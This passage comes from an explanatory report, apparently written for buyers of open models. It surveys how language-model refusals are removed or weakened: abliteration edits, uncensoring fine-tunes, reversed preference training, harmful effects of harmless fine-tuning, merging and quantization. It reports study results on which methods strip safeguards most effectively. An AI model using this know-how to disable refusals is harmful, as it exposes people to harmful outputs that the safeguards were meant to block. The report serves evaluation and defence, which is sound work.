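Refusals did not always fall evenly across subjects. After the direction edits, the newer Gemma refused on average 49 percentage points more of the malicious-code requests than the older one, but 7 points fewer of the other requests. An uneven refusal profile alone therefore doesn't rule out abliteration.

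### Why some refusals remain

The quality of the edit seems to matter most. Different edits of Qwen3.8-27B left between 14% and 74% of requests refused, and the parent model's training cannot explain that difference because all the edits started from the same parent. Gemma-4-31B is the most extreme case. After one direction edit it refused as often as before, and anyone who had tried only that edit might have called the model resistant, but after the optimised edit it refused only 0.6% of requests. The quality of the edit could also explain why Agnihotri and colleagues found no loss of refusals in Qwen3.

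Repeating the same edit gives different results because the search for a good version starts from random choices. Young ran each edit of the two small models a second time, and the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. The intervals in the table account only for variation in the choice of requests, so they are too narrow for predicting the refusal rate after another person's edit of the same parent model.

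A model's architecture can also make an edit less effective. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of the edited weights, which restores part of the removed direction. When Young accounted for this, refusals fell by a further 3 to 20 points, but two of the four models became much less capable. Later layers can also compensate for a removed part of the network. Young cites research showing this in other settings but didn't measure it in these models.

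The parent model's training also affects how well ablation works. Besides the longer refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested, Young cites a study of a small OLMo-2 model in which varying the opening words of refusals made removing one direction less effective. Some researchers train models specifically to withstand the edit, and in one case Young cites, this cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. But a model that withstands one edit may not withstand repeated attempts. In another study Young cites, attackers who could pick the best of many attempts succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with defences, compared with 99% against the undefended model.

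Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including ones where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, though the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. Pushing a model's activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. However, removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. The proposed explanation is that all the kinds share a common core and each also has its own features, which would fit ablation reducing refusals broadly but leaving some behind.

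*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across languages, summarises research by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. It also describes evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

Young's results give little support for the idea that refusals remain mainly because the edit missed some refusal directions. If that were the main reason, removing several directions should work better than removing one, but an edit that removed four left more refusals than a refined single-direction edit on seven of the ten parent models. Young warns that this version of the four-direction edit may understate what the approach can do, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the quality of the removal can matter more than the number of directions removed.

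### Near-total compliance as a sign of abliteration

A buyer usually finds models that someone chose to upload, and these may differ from the ones a researcher makes under fixed rules. Young limited how much each edit could change the parent model and how long the search could run. An uploader can accept a bigger change and try again if too many refusals remain.

The eight public abliterated models in Young's study had an average refusal rate of 6.4%, and four of them refused less often than the best of Young's edits of the same parent model. For instance, a public edit of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the time, and one of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%. Their average scores on ability tests stayed within a point of their parents' scores.

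Eight models are a small sample, and not all public edits work that well. Another public version of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the optimised edit, refused 26.4% of requests. Uploaders' figures are not very reliable. One uploader reported no refusals in 100 requests for an edited Qwen3.8-27B, but when Young applied the same kind of edit twice, the two resulting models refused 59 and 63 of 100.

A buyer should therefore expect a competent public abliteration to refuse less than about 10% of harmful requests when its parent refused most of them. A low refusal rate is stronger evidence of deliberate removal than a higher rate is evidence against abliteration. A derivative of Qwen3.8-27B that still refuses 40% of harmful requests has lost more than half of its parent's refusals, and a mediocre edit could easily have caused that. A rate near zero doesn't identify the method either, since training a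 model to comply might bring the rate just as low.

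## What uncensoring fine-tunes do to refusals

Unlike an abliterated model, an uncensoring fine-tune is made by training on examples, so its remaining refusals depend on what those examples contained and whether the starting model had already learned to refuse.

People make uncensored fine-tunes in three main ways. Some teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, using data with the refusals removed. Others take a chat model that already refuses and train it further on compliant answers. A third group trains a chat model on pairs of replies and rewards the compliant one in each pair.

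### Models that never learned to refuse

In *Uncensored Models*, a blog post about his uncensored versions of the chat models WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna, Hartford traces the refusals in the open models of 2023 to their training data. Developers had collected much of that data by asking ChatGPT questions, and it included ChatGPT's refusals as well as its answers. Models trained on the data learned when to refuse and how to word their refusals.

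Some of those refusals made little sense. In Hartford's example, the request was a word puzzle about hiding the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and the reply was a refusal to assist with espionage. A model trained on replies like this learns to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Hartford deleted as many refusals and biased answers as he could find and trained a pretrained model on the rest, otherwise copying the original developers' training. According to the description in Hugging Face's *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored*, he also deleted moralising answers so that other people could add the values they preferred later. Hartford accepts that public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions. But he argues that novelists need to write villains, that OpenAI's values are those of one culture, and that a model on someone's own computer should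 do what its owner asks.

A model trained this way learns to follow instructions but never learns that some instructions call for a refusal. It treats a request for a forged invoice much like a request for a real one. It should therefore refuse few requests in any category, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and add few disclaimers if the maker also removed the moralising.

A sibling is a more informative comparison for an uncensored fine-tune than its parent. The sibling is an ordinary chat model trained from the same pretrained model on the unfiltered data, as WizardLM-7B is for Hartford's WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. The parent is the pretrained model itself, which never refused, so comparing the fine-tune with it would show no loss of refusals.

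### Why stock refusals survive filtering

No filter finds every refusal. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 examples contains 2,000 refusals, and its maker deletes every reply that contains a phrase from a list. If the list lacks an opening that 100 of the refusals use, such as "That falls outside what I'm able to discuss", those 100 stay in the data unless they also contain a listed phrase.

Those 100 replies are only 0.2% of the examples, but they all start with the same words and probably follow similar requests, so the pattern is easy to learn. When a user later sends a similar request, the model may produce the same opening and then continue with a refusal, as every training example with that opening does. The model would therefore refuse rarely, in nearly identical words, and mostly on a few subjects.

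A refusal's wording can hint at where the model's training data came from. The ChatGPT refusal that Hartford quotes includes the words "As an AI developed by OpenAI". A model built on Meta's Llama that describes itself this way probably learned the phrase from ChatGPT's replies. This is weaker evidence for newer models, which could easily have picked up the phrase in pre-training because the web now contains many chatbot replies.

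Stock phrases from refusals can also appear in answers that comply. In the training data for a 2024 study of harmful fine-tuning, described below, one compliant reply begins "As an AI, I can write a guide". Phrase matching with a list like Young's would count this as a refusal, and so overestimate how often an uncensored fine-tune still refuses.

### Models trained to override their refusals

A chat model that refuses harmful requests can distinguish many of them from harmless ones. Fine-tuning it on compliant answers changes how it replies to harmful requests but doesn't require it to lose that ability. The fine-tuned model may therefore still refuse requests on subjects that the training examples didn't cover.

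For example, the horror writer from the first section trained a model on violent stories. That model might write any murder scene but still refuse to explain how to make a drug, in the same words as its parent. Some makers intentionally lift the restrictions on only one topic. If the examples cover many kinds of harm, refusals should fall in every category, and the profile will look much like that of a model that never learned to refuse. But a different prompt or a little more training might bring back the fine-tuned model's old refusals, which the other model never had.

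In *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, Kumar (2024) tested this kind of broad training on a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from Meta. Kumar trained one version on harmful requests with compliant replies and another on the same requests with refusals. To measure safety, Kumar gave the parent model and both versions 320 HarmBench questions and used Llama Guard to label the replies safe or unsafe. Kumar also tested all three models on 1,000 trivia questions.

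| | Parent | Trained to comply | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, out of 320 | 131 or 189 | 301 | 22 |
| Trivia answers correct | 55.1% | 52.1% | 55.5% |
| Trivia answers correct after a false statement | 49.2% | 29.1% | 44.4% |
| Perplexity of correct answers | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| Entropy of correct answers | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The table gives two numbers for the parent because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that the share of unsafe replies rose from 59.06% to 94.06%, but it also lists 131 unsafe and 189 safe replies from the parent, or 40.9% unsafe. The rise was therefore either 35 percentage points, as Kumar claims, or 53. Either starting rate is high for an unmodified chat model, so the training had fewer refusals to remove than it would in most parents.

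After the training, only 19 of the 320 replies (about 6%) were safe, which is close to the refusal rate after a competent abliteration.

The last two rows, perplexity and entropy, measure how uncertain the model's word predictions were. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, 1.22 corresponds to giving each word of the answer a probability of about 82%, and 1.42 to about 70%. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more words. Both measures rose in the version trained to comply and hardly changed in the version trained to refuse, so additional training alone doesn't explain the increase.

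The version trained to comply was also easier to mislead. In the third row, each question came after a false statement, such as the claim that Angola gained independence from Spain. The model's accuracy was 20 points lower than the parent's, and it was more confident than the parent in its wrong answers (perplexity 1.43 against 1.56). Training on examples that comply with every request may have also taught the model to accept users' claims. The experiment covers only one small model from 2024 and one set of examples, so these signs are worth checking for but are not established marks of an uncensoring fine-tune.

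10a Labs cites a more recent figure, a 2.2% refusal rate, for a much larger Dolphin model that Venice.ai commissioned from Hartford. The figure comes from Venice.ai, which sells access to the model, and Hartford used a weight edit as well as fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do alone.

### Rewarding compliance

In preference training, the model gets two replies to the same request and learns to make one more likely and the other less likely. Developers use this to teach refusals. People who want to remove them reverse the preference, so that the compliant reply becomes more likely.

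Preference training lowers the probability of refusals directly, whereas filtered data only leaves them out of the training examples. Preference training should therefore be especially effective at removing the parent model's usual refusal wording, if the rejected replies resemble what the parent would have written. Evasive replies that don't sound like refusals might remain, because the training never penalised them. The effect on disclaimers would depend on which reply in each pair had them. If the preferred replies included warnings, the model would learn to answer with a warning.

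These are predictions. 10a Labs lists preference training among the methods in use but didn't test how the resulting models refuse.

### Why the system prompt can matter

A chat model learns to reply to the whole prompt, including any system prompt. If every compliant training example began with the same system prompt, the model may have learned to comply mainly when that prompt is present. Without it, the model could go back to refusing. Its uploader might then honestly report near-total compliance, while a buyer who leaves out the recommended system prompt gets many refusals.

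A model that never learned to refuse has no earlier refusal behavior to revert to, but it may still refuse if the system prompt tells it to. Hartford wanted people to be able to add their own rules. A model trained to follow instructions will often follow an instruction to decline, as Amazon Nova Pro did in Weidener and colleagues' experiment.

A suspected fine-tune is therefore worth testing with no system prompt, with the default one in its template, and with any that the uploader recommends. A large difference between the results would be consistent with training tied to one prompt, but wouldn't prove it, because Arditi and colleagues found that models with an ablated refusal direction also complied more or less depending on the system prompt.

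### How often downloaded uncensored models comply

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five ordinary chat models. A script chose the modified models, favouring large and recent ones within each family. DeepSeek R1 drafted the 50 test requests, and Sokhansanj edited them. He avoided well-known public test sets because makers of uncensored models might have used them in training. Nearly half the requests concern things that Chinese regulations restrict, and more than a quarter concern EU rules.

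GPT-5 sorted the replies into six classes, and both partial and full answers counted as compliance. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. The average for modified models is sometimes quoted as 74%, a figure from an earlier round of grading by a DeepSeek model. The newer figure is probably more accurate, because GPT-5's labels for whether a reply complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of the 300 replies he labelled by hand, compared with 89.0% for the DeepSeek model's. Readers who need exact figures may also want to check the two-page notice on *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the journal published in January 2026.

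The 61-point difference doesn't measure how much less each modified model refuses than its parent, because only four of the 20 modified models, judging by their names, have their parent among the five ordinary ones. One of those parents, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, complied with 39% of requests before anyone modified it, while the other four ordinary models averaged about 14%.

The study also doesn't separate abliterated models from uncensoring fine-tunes. Fifteen of the 20 have "abliterated" in their names, and at least four of those 15 were also fine-tuned further. The 80% is therefore mostly an average for abliterated models, not a success rate for fine-tuning. Several of the most compliant models combined methods. The top one was a merge, and other high-ranking ones were abliterated and then fine-tuned.

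Results varied widely among the modified models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, about twice what chance would produce if each had a true rate of 80% and answered 50 requests. Size didn't explain the differences, since a model with 14 billion weights came sixth, ahead of many larger ones. The parent model's strictness didn't explain them either. Llama refused most requests and its modified versions were among the least compliant, but the ordinary Qwen models refused even more, and some of their derivatives ranked near the top.

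### Why the average falls short of total compliance

Some of the missing 20 points are not refusals. About 0.6% of the modified models' replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, and Sokhansanj counted both as non-compliance. Replies that steered the user towards a safer version of the request also counted against a model. The public abliterated models in Young's study look much better partly because Young counted only refusals, so useless replies didn't raise their refusal rate.

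A few of the requests are also hard for any model to carry out. For example, one tells the model to adjust an applicant's score in "this CV", but no CV is attached. A completely uncensored model might sensibly ask for the CV, and a grader could count that as a failure to comply.

Other replies were real refusals. Requests for biased or discriminatory content made up about a fifth of the test, and the modified models complied with them much less often than with the rest. Sokhansanj suggests that people who make uncensoring data care less about this kind of content. That would fit the idea that fine-tuning removes refusals mainly on the topics its examples cover, but most of the models were abliterated, so this explanation can't account for all the refusals. Imperfect edits probably account for many of the remaining ones, since Young's own edits also left many refusals in place.

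With only 50 requests, the result for any one model is also uncertain. If a model complies with 40 of them, the 95% interval for its compliance rate is about 67% to 89%.

### Which kind a buyer is likely to meet

In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues listed roughly three trained or fine-tuned uncensored models for every abliterated one. Abliterated models now outnumber those that lost their guardrails in other ways, according to research by NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, cited in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The same article reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure probably includes many repackaged copies, so it isn't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' count of originals. Still, the automated tool that appeared in November 2025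 accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, according to 10a Labs.

Uncensoring fine-tunes are more prominent in use than you would expect from these numbers. The Dolphin family alone is used in 499 of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, largely because a popular registry for running models on home computers offers it by default. Most other fine-tunes come from people with little track record to check. Between 69% and 75% of the accounts that used fine-tuning methods published one uncensored model and then stopped, compared with 48.7% of those that used the automated tool.

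## How ordinary fine-tuning, merging and compression weaken refusals

Like most people who adapt a model, the clinic in the first section had no wish to remove refusals and put no harmful examples in its training data. Such training can still weaken refusals. The loss can range from too small to notice to almost complete, depending on the parent model, the training method and the data.

### Harmless data and the first clear measurements

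Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first clear demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, on public collections of harmless examples. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful replies. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions and answers about images that developers use to teach a text model to handle pictures. They trained on each collection once, using the recommended settings for the Llama model.

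The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful.

| Model and training data | Replies scoring 5, before → after | Average score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.29 → 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.25 → 2.11 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 1.05 → 1.79 |
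| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 1.05 → 1.61 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | 1.05 → 1.95 |

The starting rates vary for the same model because each collection has its own system prompt, which the team used before and after training. Even the smallest increase, from 2 replies to 40, is far too large to be due to chance. But deliberate training weakens refusals much more. After the same team trained the models on 100 harmful examples, 91.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 80.0% of Llama-2's scored 5.

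The two columns together also show that harmless training mostly made the models answer some requests outright while still refusing the rest, rather than give half an answer to everything. After training on Alpaca, 53 of Llama-2's 330 replies scored 5, so the other 277 must have averaged about 1.18, and most of them must have scored 1. The same calculation for the other four rows gives averages between 1.14 and 1.29.

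With both models and every collection, refusals weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the difference comes from the pre-training text, but they tested neither idea. Another possible reason is that fraudulent emails and campaign leaflets look a lot like the writing tasks in Alpaca. Each category had only 30 requests, the same ones in every test, so part of the pattern could come from those particular requests.

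The team also tried including refusals in the training data. Adding 250 examples of safe replies to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, and both results were still well above the model's rate before fine-tuning.

### From almost no loss to near-total loss

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, weakened refusals much more with much less data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on as few as 100 Alpaca examples. They also made versions of both models with extra safety training, to see whether it would protect them.

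The study compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a test set from Qi and colleagues, that drew a reply GPT-4o mini judged unsafe.

| Parent | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
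|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| with about 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| with about 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The models with extra safety training had a perfect score before fine-tuning, but that training did little to protect their refusals. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples, the two Llama versions with extra training lost more than the plain one. A parent model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well its refusals will survive fine-tuning.

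Full fine-tuning sharply weakened refusals, but it also damaged the models in other ways. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Someone who wanted a useful model would probably notice this and start again with gentler settings. LoRA with 5,000 examples is more worrying for a buyer. Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so it would have seemed normal in ordinary use while giving unsafe replies to 44.8% of the harmful requests.

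The size of the loss also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, the unaltered chat model complied with about 55% of requests. The version trained on 10,000 additional safety examples complied with under 10%, but training it on 100 harmless examples raised that to 53%. On this test, the harmless training undid the extra safety training but left the model no more compliant than the developer's original release.

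In other experiments, fine-tuning with LoRA hardly weakened refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on 1,000 Alpaca examples each. The models' responses to 520 harmful requests then averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 1.06 after training on 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1.04 after 1,000 summaries of conversations. The clinic's letters are probably closer to those summaries than to Alpaca's mixed instructions, so if a real clinic used LoRA, its model's refusals might weaken very little.

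Fine-tuning on the same harmless data can also leave one model's refusals intact and severely weaken another's. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* shows this most clearly, using probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether its reply is harmful.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained an abliterated copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce replies that probes rated as harmless. The resulting models hardly ever refused, but they avoided harm in other ways, such as treating a request about a bomb as a request for a recipe.

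The team then used LoRA to train four of these models, and the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same 400 harmless conversations. On 40 harmful requests, one probe-trained model's StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The other three lost their safety too, while the ordinary Llama went from 0.11 to 0.12. The abliterated copy had scored 0.76 before any probe training, so the harmless conversations roughly returned the models to that state. The team suggests that the probe training had changed the abliterated model only slightly and that further training overrode this change, but they didn't test this explanation. Such models are unusual, but a buyer could come across something similar if an uploader has tried to repair an abliterated model.

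Starting safety training earlier might make it less fragile. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of filtered and rewritten pre-training text that Agnihotri and colleagues tested against abliteration. It reports that this text cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, though over-refusal rose somewhat. Maini and colleagues also taught the model to associate harmful text with a warning tag. When a model learned this association only in fine-tuning, later harmless fine-tuning broke it. This fits the idea that what a model learns early lasts longer, though their model is small, with 1.7 billion weights.

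### Why harmless examples affect refusals

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the first few words of a reply. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Here are" usually continues as an answer. Almost all replies in harmless training data go straight to the answer, so training on them makes openings like "Here are" more likely, perhaps even after a harmful request.

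Suppose that training divides the odds of a refusal opening by ten for every request. Where the parent model had a 90% chance of opening with a refusal, the chance falls to 47%, and at temperature zero the model now answers. A 99.9% chance falls only to 99%, so the model still refuses. The same reduction in odds on every request could therefore produce the uneven losses that Qi and colleagues found, with the weakest refusals going first.

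*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites a later study led by Qi, which found that safety training can act mainly on the first few words of a reply. Guo and colleagues made fine-tuned Llama models begin every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Unsafe replies fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. This shows that the opening matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that the models still recognised harm, because a model that has just apologised may well refuse harmless requests too, and the study reports no comparison with harmless requests.

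Fine-tuning may also weaken refusals through forgetting, since a network trained on a new task often gets worse at old ones. Qi and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, along with a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. General forgetting doesn't fit Guo and colleagues' LoRA results well, since Llama lost many refusals but only about three points on MMLU. It is more plausible for full fine-tuning with 5,000 examples, where everything got worse together.

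Guo and colleagues also found that a few safety examples could restore refusals. Ten brought unsafe replies down to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. They conclude that the model had kept its knowledge of what is harmful. But a model that refuses everything would also score 0%. Wang and colleagues produced such a model by training it only on one fixed refusal, and it refused all 200 harmless instructions they tried. Guo and colleagues checked their recovered models with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which might not reveal whether the models also refused harmless requests.

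Harmless examples may also differ in how much they resemble harmful ones. Training on an example nudges each weight up or down, and the list of nudges is called the example's gradient. Some harmless examples have gradients that point in nearly the same direction as those of harmful ones. In work that Guo's and Wang's teams both cite, He and colleagues selected such examples and found that training on them weakens refusals.

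Guo and colleagues tried the reverse, picking the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety. After training on these, the ordinary Llama gave unsafe replies 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%, and in one of the versions with extra safety training it led to a higher rate than random examples did. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three models on He's selection of the 100 most harmful-looking examples. The average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's replies rose to 1.59, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data, but the other two models barely changed. How closely the training examples resemble harmful data seems to affect how many refusals a model loses, but a model can lose most of its refusals even without that resemblance.

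Guo and colleagues' explanation is that harmless training disrupts the routing from recognising harm to refusing. On this account, the middle layers still represent the request as harmful, but the last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. This would fit the evidence mentioned earlier that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

To support this explanation, the researchers translated the activations after each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still became more likely towards the end, but words that begin an answer rose earlier and higher. The researchers also measured how sensitive the model's replies were to small changes in the weights. In one part of the last layer, fine-tuning made this sensitivity 11.2 times greater for refusals, but only about 1.2 times greater for science questions.

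Finally, they copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying those after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This proves little, because hardly any computation remains after the last layer, so copying its output is almost the same as copying the model's next word, wherever in the network the change began. The first two measurements are better evidence, and they make the routing account plausible for these two small models. The routing account is also compatible with the first-words explanation, since the disrupted step chooses how a reply opens.

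### Harmless requests that the parent would refuse

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for why some harmless data does more damage than other data. They argue that the damage comes from training examples that answer requests the parent would have refused, and these requests can be innocent. The clinic's letters might mention overdoses, suicide attempts and doses of morphine, and a cautious parent might refuse to write some of them. Training the model on those letters would then teach it to answer where it used to refuse.

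To test this, they reworded harmless Alpaca instructions so that the parent was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the reworded instructions before training and 1.9% afterwards. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples as harmful. The table gives the average harmfulness of replies to the 520 harmful test requests, on the 1-to-5 scale.

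| Model | After ordinary Alpaca data | After reworded data | After harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The models applied what they learned to harmful requests only if they couldn't learn it as a narrow exception. A side experiment used two sets of harmless instructions that Llama-3.1-8B refused about equally often, at 94% and 91%. In the first set, a simple surface pattern identified the altered instructions, and after training the model failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. The second set had no such pattern, and after training on it the model failed to refuse 69%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is very large.

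The effect also depends on how many of the examples are reworded. When 10% of a 1,000-example training set for Llama-3.2-3B was reworded, the model replied to 11% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. That figure rose to 15% with half the examples reworded, 72% with 90% reworded, and 94% with all of them reworded. But adding other data to a large number of reworded examples gave little protection. The figure was still 96% when 1,000 reworded examples were mixed with 2,000 conversation summaries, so that only a third of the data was reworded. A clinic with a few alarming letters should therefore be fairly safe from this effect, but one with a great many can't count on routine letters to offset them. A poison-control service would be at greater risk, since its training examples might all look alarming to the parent model.

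The team built this data on purpose, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how often it causes accidents. Wang and colleagues also paired the reworded instructions with refusals, to test whether safety would survive if the training didn't replace refusals with answers. This important check was inconclusive because the models ended up refusing most or all harmless instructions too.

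### Merging and compression

The simplest way to merge two models is to take a weighted average of their weights:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_A + \alpha\,W_B$$

Here $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the weights of the two models and $\alpha$ is the second model's share of the merge. If both are chat models that learned to refuse and descend from the same pretrained model, the average should keep much of what they share, including refusals. If the second never learned to refuse, an equal merge keeps only half of the weight change that made the first refuse.

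In the two-number example from the section on ablation, abliteration moved the harmful average from (7, 1) to (4, −3). An equal merge of the abliterated copy with the original model would move it roughly halfway, to (5.5, −1), leaving half of its refusal signal. The merged model might still refuse requests that the original refused firmly, but it would answer borderline ones. A merge could therefore inherit a deliberate edit from one of its source models and look as if its refusals had been slightly weakened by accident. Even the person who made the merge might not know about the edit.

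This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The most compliant of Sokhansanj's 20 modified models was a merge, but he chose all 20 because they seemed uncensored, so they are weak evidence about merges that people make to improve a model's prose.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Four bits per weight allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256, so the rounding errors are much larger at four bits. These errors have no particular connection with refusal. They should mostly affect requests on which the parent model was nearly undecided, and could push some towards refusal and others towards an answer. A large drop in refusals would be surprising after careful eight-bit quantization, but less so after much heavier compression.

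The order of fine-tuning and compression could also matter. Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes refusals less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and that harmless fine-tuning makes them more sensitive again in the last layers. If this also applies to the rounding errors from compression, compressing a fine-tuned model would be more likely to weaken its refusals than compressing its parent.

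Comparing results from different studies can't show the effect of compression, because the requests and graders account for too much of the difference. Kumar's compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to at least 41% of HarmBench questions, while the uncompressed model in Guo and colleagues' study did so for 6.2% of HEx-PHI requests. But an uncompressed chat model in the same study complied with about 55% of StrongREJECT requests, so the gap isn't good evidence that compression weakens refusals. Measuring the effect well requires running the same test on the compressed and uncompressed versions of one model.

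### Training settings and chance

Harsher training usually removes more refusals. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, or used fewer examples per step, Llama-2 generally became more harmful. Going through the data more times didn't always increase harmfulness. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model trained for too long also gets worse at writing harmful answers. This could explain why most of Guo and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models gave fewer unsafe replies after 5,000 examples than after 100.

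Results also vary with the random seed, the number that determines chance events in training such as the order of the examples. How much they vary is not well known. Guo and colleagues used two seeds but reported only averages. However, they reported the ordinary 100-example experiment on the Llama models twice, and the two sets of figures differ by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues' results look less stable. When they added 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 conversation summaries to the reworded data, the harmfulness scores were 1.76, 1.86, 2.43 and 1.90. More harmless data should dilute the effect steadily if it dilutes it at all, so variation between runs probably explains much of the difference between these scores. The probe study used three seeds, but the spread it reports can't come from seeds alone, because the models have a similar spread before fine-tuning. Someone who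 retrains a model with the same data and settings should test the new version rather than rely on the old results.

### Partial compliance as a sign of an accident

Partial compliance is weak evidence that a model's refusals were weakened by accident, because deliberate removal sometimes has only a partial effect and ordinary adaptation sometimes has a large one. Qi and colleagues' results mostly separate the two, with 12% to 32% of replies scoring 5 after harmless training and 80% or more after training on 100 harmful examples. With only 10 harmful examples, however, the figure for Llama-2 was 50%. Later results separate them less clearly. In Guo and colleagues' study alone, rates of unsafe replies after harmless training ranged from 0.1% to 85.7%.

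Deliberate removal varies just as much, as Young's edits showed. A model that answers half of the requests its parent refused could be a mediocre abliteration, an equal merge with an abliterated model or a badly tuned adaptation.

A buyer can learn more from the extremes. If a model has lost almost no refusals, either nobody tried to remove them or the attempt failed. If it refuses almost nothing and its parent was strict, deliberate removal is much more likely, because even the most damaging training on harmless data left an ordinary chat model giving no unsafe reply to some requests. The probe-trained models are the exception. One of them scored 0.83 for harmfulness after training on harmless data, close to the 0.86 that the ordinary Llama scored after training on 400 conversations, 80 of which were harmful. A buyer could not tell from those two scores which model's training data was harmless,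 although the first model did have an abliterated ancestor.

Looking at individual replies helps only a little. Most of Qi and colleagues' models answered some requests in full and refused the rest. Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently after training on Wang and colleagues' reworded data. Phrase matching found no refusal in 94% of its replies, but their average harmfulness was only 2.82 out of 5, so many of them neither refused nor gave much help. Harmless training can apparently produce either pattern, so a buyer who finds a middling compliance rate has to look at which requests the model no longer refuses.

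## Disclaimers, partial answers and gaps between kinds of harm

When a model's compliance rate doesn't show how it lost its refusals, the wording of its replies and the subjects it still refuses may give clues.

### Replies between a refusal and a plain answer

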